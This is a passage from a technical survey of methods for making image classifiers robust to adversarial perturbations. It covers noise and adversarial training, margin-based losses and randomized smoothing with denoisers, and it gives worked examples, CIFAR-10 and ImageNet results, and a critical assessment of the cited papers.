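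Bartoldson and colleagues describe an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that is far more robust on new images than standard networks are, with a number of parameters that current hardware can handle. The exponential bound is therefore clearly not what keeps standard networks fragile, at least for CIFAR-10.

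## Training trials: perturbing inputs and hidden layers under the same loss

Some training methods keep the loss formula and the labels but alter the signals passing through the network. They add random noise to the inputs, or worst-case perturbations to the inputs and every hidden layer. This changes the objective, and for simple models the change amounts to a penalty on steepness.

### Input noise as a penalty

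Gaussian input noise with variance σ² adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error of a linear model, as the two-point example showed. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this result to networks. He expanded the score F around each example and averaged the squared error over small noise. This adds two terms to the original error:

σ²‖∇F(x)‖² + σ²(F(x) − y)ΔF(x).

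Here ∇F is the gradient with respect to the input and ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives. The second term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it is negligible at the minimum, where the network's score is close to the average target for that input. Small noise therefore penalizes the squared norm of the score's gradient at the training inputs.

Under cross-entropy, the penalty depends on the network's confidence. If p is the predicted probability of one of two classes, Bishop's penalty is proportional to ‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), which equals p(1 − p)‖∇F‖², where F is the score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary but about 0.00005 at an output margin of 10. Training with small noise therefore barely penalizes a steep score at a confidently classified example, even if the boundary is close to that example because the score is so steep.

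Larger noise has a stronger effect. For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies every example's loss by e^(σ²‖w‖²/2). In the two-point example, the expected loss is then

2 exp(−w₁ + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)/2).

By direct calculation, the loss has its minimum at w₁ = 1/σ² and w₂ = 0, which gives the best possible margin of 1. As very small gradient steps raise w₁ from 1 towards 1/σ², w₂ shrinks from 10 in proportion to 1 − σ²w₁. With σ = 0.5, w₁ only has to reach 4, so training soon removes the fragile weight, w₂.

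With σ = 0.1, w₁ has to reach 100, when the loss and its gradient are very small. At w₁ ≈ 20.7, the margin is 0.93, compared with 0.90 without noise. Training on clean inputs under the logistic loss took about 460 million steps to bring w₁ to 20.7. Noise much smaller than the achievable margin therefore has little effect in a realistic training run.

### Noise training and worst-case perturbations

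Training on noisy inputs directly optimizes a network to classify such inputs correctly, but it has a much weaker effect on robustness to worst-case perturbations in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 3,072 values, noise twenty times as long as the margin changed the class in only about 0.3% of draws. A network with such a margin makes almost no errors on the noisy images, so training on them does little to move the boundary farther away.

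In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared training with random noise to adversarial training on MNIST, using a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25. A network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random changes of +0.25 or −0.25 to every pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise of up to 0.25, and 17.9% after adversarial training. Random noise hardly helped even against this weak attack, and stronger attacks would probably raise the 17.9% figure.

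Noise training helps more if the final classifier also averages its predictions over noisy copies of the input, but this averaging is added after training.

### Persistent excitation

Nar and Sastry's method uses worst-case perturbations instead of noise. The idea comes from adaptive control, where an algorithm estimates a system's unknown parameters while the system is running. The estimates can be wrong even when the prediction error goes to zero, because the signals may fade before the algorithm can identify the parameters.

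An example with one parameter shows this. Suppose the true value is 1, the estimate starts at 0, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1. If the input and its target both start at 1 and halve after every step, the prediction error tends to zero, but the estimate levels off at about 0.13. A signal is persistently exciting if its total energy along every direction, over every period of some fixed length, stays above a fixed positive level, which is impossible for an input that shrinks to zero.

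In a network, the signals from each layer excite the parameters of the next. Nar and Sastry see two ways this excitation can fail. Under cross-entropy, correctly classified examples contribute less and less to the gradient as training continues. The signals may also lack some directions entirely, as in the two-point example.

The second failure is common in deep linear networks. Nar and Sastry extended their rank-one theorem for cross-entropy to any differentiable loss with weight decay on every layer. If gradient descent converges in a network with a single output, every weight matrix has rank 1. At a stationary point, the weight-decay term for a layer must cancel the gradient of the loss. That gradient is the product of a column vector, which comes from the later layers, and a row vector, which comes from the data and the earlier layers, so the weight matrix must have the same form. The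 signals entering each later layer then all lie along one line, however many training examples there are.

Nar and Sastry conclude that adding training data is not an effective remedy, but the theorem supports this only for linear networks with one output. With ten outputs, the same argument allows a rank of up to ten, and a nonlinear network can have richer signals.

### Why Nar and Sastry perturb every layer

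Their remedy is to supply the missing excitation from outside. For a linear model w·x, a perturbation of size at most ε can lower or raise the output by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. Averaging the squared errors at these two extremes gives

(y − w·x)² + ε²‖w‖\*².

Fitting both extremes to the target is therefore exactly equivalent to penalising the weights. With l2 perturbations, the penalty is the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = ε, although the noise is typically √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation. With l-infinity perturbations, the penalty uses the l1 norm of the weights, a penalty that noise of equal variance in every pixel does not produce.

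Perturbing only the input may barely change the signals that later layers receive. Nar and Sastry give an example in which the first two input coordinates are zero in all the training data, and a hidden neuron outputs their product. If perturbations change each coordinate by at most 0.02, the neuron's output changes by at most 0.0004, so training barely tests how later layers respond to it. A new input with both coordinates at 0.5 would produce an output of 0.25, more than 600 times as large. Perturbing the neuron's output directly by 0.02 tests that response much more strongly.

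This argument concerns inputs far from the training data. It can explain why robustness on training images doesn't carry over to test images, but not why the boundary lies so close to the training images.

### The algorithm

Nar and Sastry add a perturbation to the signal entering each layer, just before the layer's weights act on it. The perturbations for all layers together form d, and each has a limited size. Training repeats these steps:

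1. Choose a training example at random.
2. Search for the permitted d that makes the network's output as large as possible.
3. Search for the permitted d that makes the output as small as possible.
4. Compute the squared error between the target and the output in each case, and add the two errors.
5. Update the parameters along the gradient of this sum, using momentum.

The method is closely related to adversarial training. Squared error is always largest at one end of the range of possible outputs, so one of the two searches finds the worst case. If only the input is perturbed, the average of the two errors is therefore between half and all of the adversarial loss. Nar and Sastry still distinguish their method from adversarial training, saying that theirs keeps all the outputs around an example close to the target, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst loss.

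The algorithm must be modified to work with cross-entropy, because this loss keeps the weights and hidden signals growing, which makes a perturbation of fixed size negligible. Nar and Sastry suggest using multiplicative perturbations of the hidden signals instead.

A similar problem can arise under squared error. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the second layer's weights by ten changes neither the outputs nor the effect of input perturbations, but it reduces the effect of a fixed hidden perturbation to a tenth. A network can therefore reduce the hidden-layer part of the objective without becoming more robust to changes in its input.

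### Horses and planes

Nar and Sastry tested the algorithm on two CIFAR-10 classes, horses and planes, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The network used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, and had no batch normalisation. They limited the perturbations in every layer to an l-infinity radius of 0.005, 0.010 or 0.020. A change of 1.0 on their pixel scale is half the full range, so the largest radius is about 1% of the range, or 2.5 of the usual 255 steps.

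Even small perturbations clearly increased the margins of the training images compared with standard training. At a radius of 0.020, the network could no longer fit all the training data, but it had the largest margins on test images.

They then compared perturbing every layer with perturbing only the input, both at a radius of 0.020. Perturbing only the input substantially increased the training margins but did not improve the test margins. When they perturbed every layer, the training and test margins had similar distributions.

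This comparison does not isolate the benefit of perturbing hidden layers, because adding perturbations of the same radius to several more layers makes the total disturbance stronger, and stronger disturbances had already given larger test margins. A fair test would also try larger radii for the input-only network. Input perturbations did not improve test results, which is unusual because adversarial training gives large gains on CIFAR-10 test images in other work. The small network and the two-class training set of 10,000 images may partly explain this difference.

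The evidence is also narrow. Nar and Sastry measured the margins with a single attack, projected gradient descent, so the larger margins could partly reflect greater difficulty in finding small perturbations that change the network's classification. They present the results as curves without a numerical summary.

### A follow-up that changes the learning rate

The experiment does not appear to have been replicated independently. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea without the perturbations. It describes the layer-wise noise as an optimisation trick that Nar and Sastry needed because their conditions did not scale to deep networks.

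Sridhar and colleagues instead keep the learning rate below 1/𝓛, where 𝓛 is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters. They claim that gradient descent then converges to the model's "true parameters", which they conjecture to be the most robust solution. Their proof also assumes that no step points away from these parameters.

The two-point example contradicts the theorem. Under squared error, the classifier x₁ + 10x₂ fits both targets exactly, so the loss gradient there is zero and gradient descent never leaves it, whatever the learning rate. All the stated assumptions hold, but the weights do not approach the robust solution x₁. The proof shows that each step can be matched to a system with some excitation in every direction, but it lets that excitation become arbitrarily weak, while persistent excitation requires a fixed minimum.

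The experiments do not depend on the theorem. With standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the modified learning-rate schedule raised accuracy under projected gradient descent by up to 15 percentage points at a radius of 1/255. This is evidence that the schedule matters and agrees with the trials by Zimmer and Karame, but the radius is only an eighth of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, the schedule raised the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack by at most 0.7 points.

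### Training on pairs of examples

Other methods change the objective openly. Like training with finer labels, they show how much a different objective can achieve, though not what standard training could do. Differential training, which Nar and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the loss to pairs of examples from opposite classes. For a linear classifier, they minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

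over all pairs with xᵢ in the positive class and xⱼ in the negative class. The bias cancels in the difference, and so does any coordinate that the two examples share. For the earlier points (1, 11) and (1, 9), the difference is (0, 2), so training from zero weights never puts weight on the useless first coordinate. Placing the boundary halfway between the classes afterwards gives a margin of 1, compared with 0.20 under ordinary cross-entropy.

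This loss did not produce large input margins in networks, so Nar and colleagues switched to a squared loss that pushes the difference between the two scores towards 1. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on the horse and plane images. Its test accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. Projected gradient descent failed to find adversarial examples for most training or test images without large changes. The network also kept much higher accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small successful perturbations.

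Pairing probably does not explain this result. Suppose each class has N examples. Let S be the summed squared deviation of the scores from their class means, and let g be the gap between the two means. Expanding the squared pairwise loss and dividing by N gives

S + N(g − 1)².

Ordinary squared error with targets of +1/2 and −1/2, and the best possible bias, gives S + N(g − 1)²/2. The two losses differ only by a factor of two in the second term, and both are zero for the same classifiers, apart from the bias. Yet Nar and Sastry later trained a similar network on the same two classes with ordinary squared error and did not get a large margin on test images. Differences in optimisation could explain this, or an attack that worked poorly on the differentially trained network. Evaluating both networks with AutoAttack would help distinguish these explanations.

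### What adversarial training changes

The effect of adversarial training is easiest to see in a linear classifier. The worst l-infinity perturbation of size c lowers the score of the correct class by c‖w‖₁, so the logistic loss on an example with label y becomes

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁)).

Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction that maximises the smallest value of y w·x − c‖w‖₁ among weight vectors of l2 length one. This holds for any constant step size if some linear classifier without a bias stays correct under all perturbations of size c.

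This direction can be very different from the standard one. In the earlier example with one strong coordinate and 783 weak ones of size 1, standard training gives an l-infinity margin of 1.93 out of a possible 28. By direct calculation, adversarial training with radius c = 0.5 raises the margin only to 2.8 in the limit. With c = 1, a perturbation can erase all the weak coordinates, so the classifier gives them no weight and the margin reaches 28. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether the training radius is large enough to erase the weak coordinates.

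Convergence to the limit is still slow under the changed objective. Feng and Paudice proved that the distance to the limiting direction shrinks as log log t/log t, where t is the number of steps, and that no better rate holds in general. They also found that large constant step sizes, which speed up standard logistic regression, can fail to speed up adversarial training, and that the loss can keep rising at some steps however long training continues.

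On images, adversarial training has produced the largest gains of the methods compared here, as in the CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues describe.

### Moving the boundary directly

A loss can include the margin explicitly, whereas adversarial training does not measure it. To increase an example's input margin R, training has to change the score gap at the nearest boundary point x̂, because that is where the gap is zero. If a small parameter change raises the gap at x̂, the boundary moves away from the example by about the increase divided by the steepness of the gap at x̂. Raising the gap at the example itself may not move the boundary.

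Ding, Sharma and colleagues built *MMA Training* (2018) on this observation. For each correctly classified example, they search for the shortest perturbation that changes the classification and reduce the loss at that point. The training radius therefore varies by example instead of being fixed.

Elsayed and colleagues avoid the search by penalising an example if their linear estimate of its margin is below a target γ. To save computation, they treat the steepness in that estimate as a constant when they compute the parameter gradients. The updates can then raise the output margin, but the gradients give no incentive to make the score less steep. For a linear classifier, enlarging the weights would appear to reduce the penalty, although it leaves every input margin unchanged.

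Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested how much such choices matter. They compared Elsayed and colleagues' loss with DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), a later method by Xu and colleagues that adds several components:

- a burn-in period of standard training before the margin loss begins;
- an exponential loss meant to give priority to the smallest margins;
- an iterative search for the nearest boundary point, called FAB;
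- a smooth approximation to the boundary that reduces computation;
- an accurate gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters.

Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at a radius of 8/255. For each method, the table gives the test accuracy in per cent of the version that did best under APGD-CE. This attack, one of the four in AutoAttack, is an improved form of projected gradient descent that follows the cross-entropy gradient. The weight is the multiplier on the margin loss.

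| Training method | No perturbation | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsayed and colleagues' loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

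Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in, the exponential loss and the accurate margin gradient all improve robustness, but that a more precise estimate of the margin does not necessarily help. The AutoAttack results support only the conclusion about the gradient. A network that keeps 49% accuracy under APGD-CE but almost none under four attacks has adversarial examples within the radius for nearly every image, and APGD-CE failed to find many of them. The loss probably increased the output margins without reducing the steepness, which made the cross-entropy gradient too small to guide the attack.

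The exponential loss is also unlikely to have caused the jump to 49%. With the settings that Brooks and colleagues took from DyART, the pressure on an example is proportional to e^(−3R) up to R = 16/255. It falls only from 1 to 0.83 over that range, so the smallest margins get only slightly more pressure than larger ones. Adding the loss at a weight of 25 made almost no difference, and the large increase came when they raised the weight to 1,000.

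DyART is the only method in the table with substantial robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues suspect that its accurate margin gradient is responsible, which fits the way the boundary moves, but they list no variant of DyART with only that gradient replaced. DyART also lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed images. Its developers trained it with ten million additional synthetic images and averaged the weights over training. Brooks and colleagues did neither, so their figures do not show the method's best trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

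## Guarantees and repairs applied after training

Randomised smoothing leaves the trained network unchanged, uses it to classify many noisy copies of each input, and returns the most common answer. The resulting classifier has a guaranteed input margin, up to a small probability of error, however large or irregular the network is. Another repair refits only the last layer to maximise the margin in feature space, but this does not guarantee a margin in input space.

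### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the class that f most often gives to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of g at x cannot change under any l2 perturbation shorter than

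R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here A is the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x, pA is the probability of that class, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If pA falls to 0.8 and pB rises to 0.2, the radius shrinks by nearly two thirds, to 0.42, even though class A still wins four votes in five.

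The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Class A occupies a region containing a share pA of the original cloud, and the worst such region is the one that loses the most probability when the cloud moves. Both clouds are Gaussians of the same shape, so the ratio of their densities depends only on the position along δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and class A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses it. The formula gives exactly this distance when pB is 1 − pA. Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same probabilities and its prediction changes just beyond R.

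Smoothing does not change a linear classifier, because the noise is symmetric. In that case g is the same as f, and R equals the exact input margin. The fragile classifier x₁ + 10x₂ from the two-point example still has a margin of 0.1 after smoothing. Smoothing helps when a region of the wrong class is close to the input but contains few of the noisy copies. For example, a classifier on the real line that outputs A everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11 has a margin of 0.1 at 0. With σ = 0.5, fewer than 1% of the noisy copies land in that interval, and the smoothed classifier has a guaranteed radius of about 1.2.

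Cohen and colleagues also point to a later result connecting smoothing with the Lipschitz bound. If pA(x) is the probability of class A at x, then Φ⁻¹(pA(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore produces a score with a known limit on its steepness, even when nobody can compute a useful limit for the network itself.

### Certifying a radius from a sample

For a neural network, the exact value of pA is out of reach, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

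1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many the network puts in A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, report A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), taking pB to be at most one minus the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new because A was chosen for being common in the first, so the first count would tend to overstate pA.

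The number of copies limits the radius. If 99 of 100 copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.67. If 9,900 of 10,000 agree, it is 1.11, close to the 1.16 that an exact pA of 0.99 would give. Even if all n copies agree, we can conclude only that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius at 1.5σ for 100 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. A radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 copies by Cohen and colleagues' formula, although they give the figure as about 100,000. Certifying a much larger radius takes more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

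Certification is slow. On one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without computing a radius is much faster. On ImageNet it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

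### Why ordinary networks fail under the noise

Standard networks withstand random noise several times as long as their input margins, but smoothing adds much longer noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 14, whereas attacks of length 0.2 often succeed. As Cohen and colleagues explain, the distribution of images with this much noise hardly overlaps with that of natural images, so a network that has never trained on such noisy images can't be expected to classify them correctly.

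Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) found in *Denoised Smoothing* that smoothing a standard CIFAR-10 network directly reduced its accuracy on unperturbed images to about 10%, the level of chance. On ImageNet, they could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for only 4% of images.

A large certified radius is of little use if the network's predictions are wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for three older l1-norm methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise. Their certified accuracy was between 7% and 13% at every radius from 0.5 to 3.0. Certified accuracy normally drops steeply as the radius grows, so these networks were probably assigning almost every noisy image to the same class. A network that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust but classifies only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

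Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by training the base classifier on noisy images, which changes the training objective.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, a denoiser D, to remove noise from each noisy copy before the classifier receives it. The base classifier in the vote is then f(D(x + noise)), and the formula for R still applies. Attackers had broken earlier defences that used denoisers to remove the adversarial perturbation itself. This denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise, and the guarantee comes from the vote.

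The denoiser has its own training objective. Salman and colleagues tried two:

- The reconstruction objective is the mean squared difference between the denoised image and the original. It needs no labels.
- The stability objective is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the class it gives the clean image. The classifier stays fixed, but its gradients train the denoiser.

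The stability objective gave better certified accuracy, even though the denoised images had strange artefacts. If a classifier is offered only as an online service, users cannot access its gradients, so Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers. They tested this on four commercial services, using 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images. The denoiser improved certified accuracy on all four, but with σ = 0.25 and the usual error rate, 100 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.38.

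Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need to train a special denoiser by using an existing diffusion model. Diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, learn to recover images from Gaussian noise of many strengths. They find the step t in the model's noise schedule that matches σ, rescale the noisy image as the model expects, run the model once to estimate the clean image, and pass the estimate to a standard classifier.

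The full diffusion process produces sharper pictures but worse classifications, because each step adds noise and the model adds details that were not in the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra denoising steps add variance and lower accuracy on clean images. A deterministic procedure that runs the diffusion model 35 times avoids the added noise. At σ = 1, it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

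Diffusion models seem to be good denoisers because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise with σ = 0.5, and a classifier recognised 60.1% of the images that this model denoised at that level. The classifier recognised 72.3% when the denoising model was trained on the full range of noise levels.

### Certified accuracy so far

Even a good denoiser makes errors. If ε is the true noise, scaled to variance 1, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

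x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier therefore receives a slightly inaccurate image, and the error grows with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, choosing the noise to maximize the classifier's loss. This improves the result, but the method no longer leaves the classifier unchanged.

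Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The table gives it for ImageNet, at l2 radii measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. BEiT is a large transformer.

| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Standard ResNet-50 with a custom denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
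| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 29 | 12 |
| Standard BEiT with a diffusion denoiser | 71 | 54 | 38 | 13 |
| BEiT fine-tuned on worst-case denoised images, with a diffusion denoiser | 74 | 64 | 56 | 29 |

The first two rows are from Salman and colleagues, the third uses Cohen and colleagues' method, the fourth is from Carlini and colleagues, and the fifth is from Hedayatnia and colleagues. Part of the increase from 33% to 71% comes from the classifier, since BEiT is a much stronger network than ResNet-50. The fifth row uses only 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. It also uses a smaller BEiT than the fourth. Without fine-tuning, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62% with this network at a radius of 0.5 and 13% at 3.0, so fine-tuning added 12 and 16 points respectively.

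A CIFAR-10 result is more informative about standard training. Carlini and colleagues used a wide residual network trained only on CIFAR-10, which was 95.2% accurate on its own. Behind the denoiser, with σ = 0.25, it was 83.8% accurate on unperturbed images and certifiably correct on 70.6% at a radius of 0.25. Ma and colleagues' SGD network was only 37.6% accurate under attacks of size 0.2. The architectures differ, but the comparison is conservative because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A classifier trained on clean images with an ordinary loss can therefore be part of a much more robust system, although clean accuracy fell by about 11 points here.

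Part of the robustness comes from the diffusion model, which learned what images look like by removing noise from them. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model as the classifier itself. Without extra data, they certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5, compared with 69.6% and 62.8% for Hedayatnia and colleagues.

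Diffusion models also add computation. Carlini and colleagues report a speed of 825 noisy images per second for CIFAR-10, at which 100,000 copies take two minutes. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that DensePure, which runs many denoising steps and takes a vote among the results, needs up to 52 minutes for one ImageNet image. They replaced the standard classifier, rather than repairing it, with a new network trained to classify noisy images in a single pass. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about 1/85 of the computation.

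Several papers from 2026 aim mainly to reduce the computation that randomized smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linearised version of the network, and reports nearly ten times faster certification with higher certified accuracy. *RRISE* explores whether a second model can learn to predict the certified radius, which would avoid thousands of passes through the network for each new image.

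### What a certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network, used without the noise and the vote, still has adversarial examples as close as before. With a denoiser, the guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together. The guarantee is only that the prediction stays the same within the radius, so the prediction can still be wrong.

The guarantee applies only to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A deployed system uses finitely many, so its vote can give a different result or lead it to abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain most of the time instead of giving a useful answer.

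Gaussian noise protects against l2 perturbations, but the guarantee is much weaker in the l-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by c gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 55c. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 pixel steps, while the usual benchmark allows 8. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a third of a step. Other noise distributions, such as Laplace or uniform noise for the l1 norm, give guarantees in other norms.

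Each certificate can also be wrong. At the usual setting, the sampling procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of reporting too large a radius, so as many as ten false certificates would be expected among 10,000 certified images. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic Lipschitz guarantees, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower error rate would take many more samples. But when all the copies agree, the number needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error rate, so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. With 100,000 copies, the same change would reduce the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The more serious practical objection is that smoothing requires thousands of passes per image.

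Some certificates that take less computation give a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) contrasts the classical pointwise guarantee, which holds for each certified input, with a marginal one, which holds on average over inputs and so can be true even when particular inputs are unprotected.

### Refitting the last layer

A repair that changes only the last layer takes much less computation. It keeps the earlier layers frozen, computes the features φ(x) of every training example, and fits a hard-margin SVM to them. If the features are linearly separable, this gives the largest feature-space margin that any last layer can have. Training the last layer by gradient descent on the cross-entropy would approach a similar solution, but far more slowly.

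The earlier layers decide what this is worth in the input space. If their Lipschitz constant is K, then

input margin ≥ feature margin / K.

A larger feature margin raises this lower bound, but the input margin can still fall. For instance, if the earlier layers multiply the second coordinate by 100, a positive example at (1, 0.1) has features (1, 10), and a negative one at (−1, −0.1) has features (−1, −10).

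| Last layer | Feature margin | Guaranteed input margin | Actual input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first feature only | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Refitted for maximum margin | 10.05 | 0.1005 | 0.101 |

The SVM puts ten times as much weight on the second feature because the classes are farthest apart there. They are far apart only because the earlier layers stretched that coordinate, and those layers stretch a perturbation just as much. Refitting raises the feature margin tenfold but cuts the input margin to a tenth. A last layer chosen for a large input margin would have to account for the stretching, which varies between inputs in a nonlinear network.

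*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) comes closest to testing the idea on images. It describes max-margin classifiers fitted to features from 18-layer residual networks and tested on images that had fooled the original networks. These classifiers resisted the images better, especially when the features came from networks trained to have low-rank representations. But the attacks targeted the original networks, so the test did not measure the max-margin classifiers' input margins.

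That difference matters because an attack that stops just past one boundary can easily fall short of another at the same distance. Suppose the original and refitted boundaries are both flat and lie 0.2 from an image, but the refitted one is tilted by 10 degrees relative to the original. A perturbation of length 0.201 straight towards the original boundary crosses it but doesn't reach the refitted one, which is 0.203 away in that direction. The attack fails against the refitted classifier even though its margin is no larger. A fair test would attack the refitted classifier directly.

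One experiment suggests that robustness lies mostly in a network's features. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, reset its last layers and retrained only those. Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose slightly when only the last block was retrained, but dropped suddenly as retraining extended to earlier layers. Robust features therefore do not need a specially trained last layer. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that small classifiers trained on the frozen features of diffusion models had some robustness without adversarial training, though less than the best adversarially trained networks.

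Neither trial shows how much a better last layer could improve robustness when the features are fragile, but the improvement has a limit. If a small perturbation moves the features of one image onto those of an image from another class, any last layer will give both the same answer and get at least one wrong.
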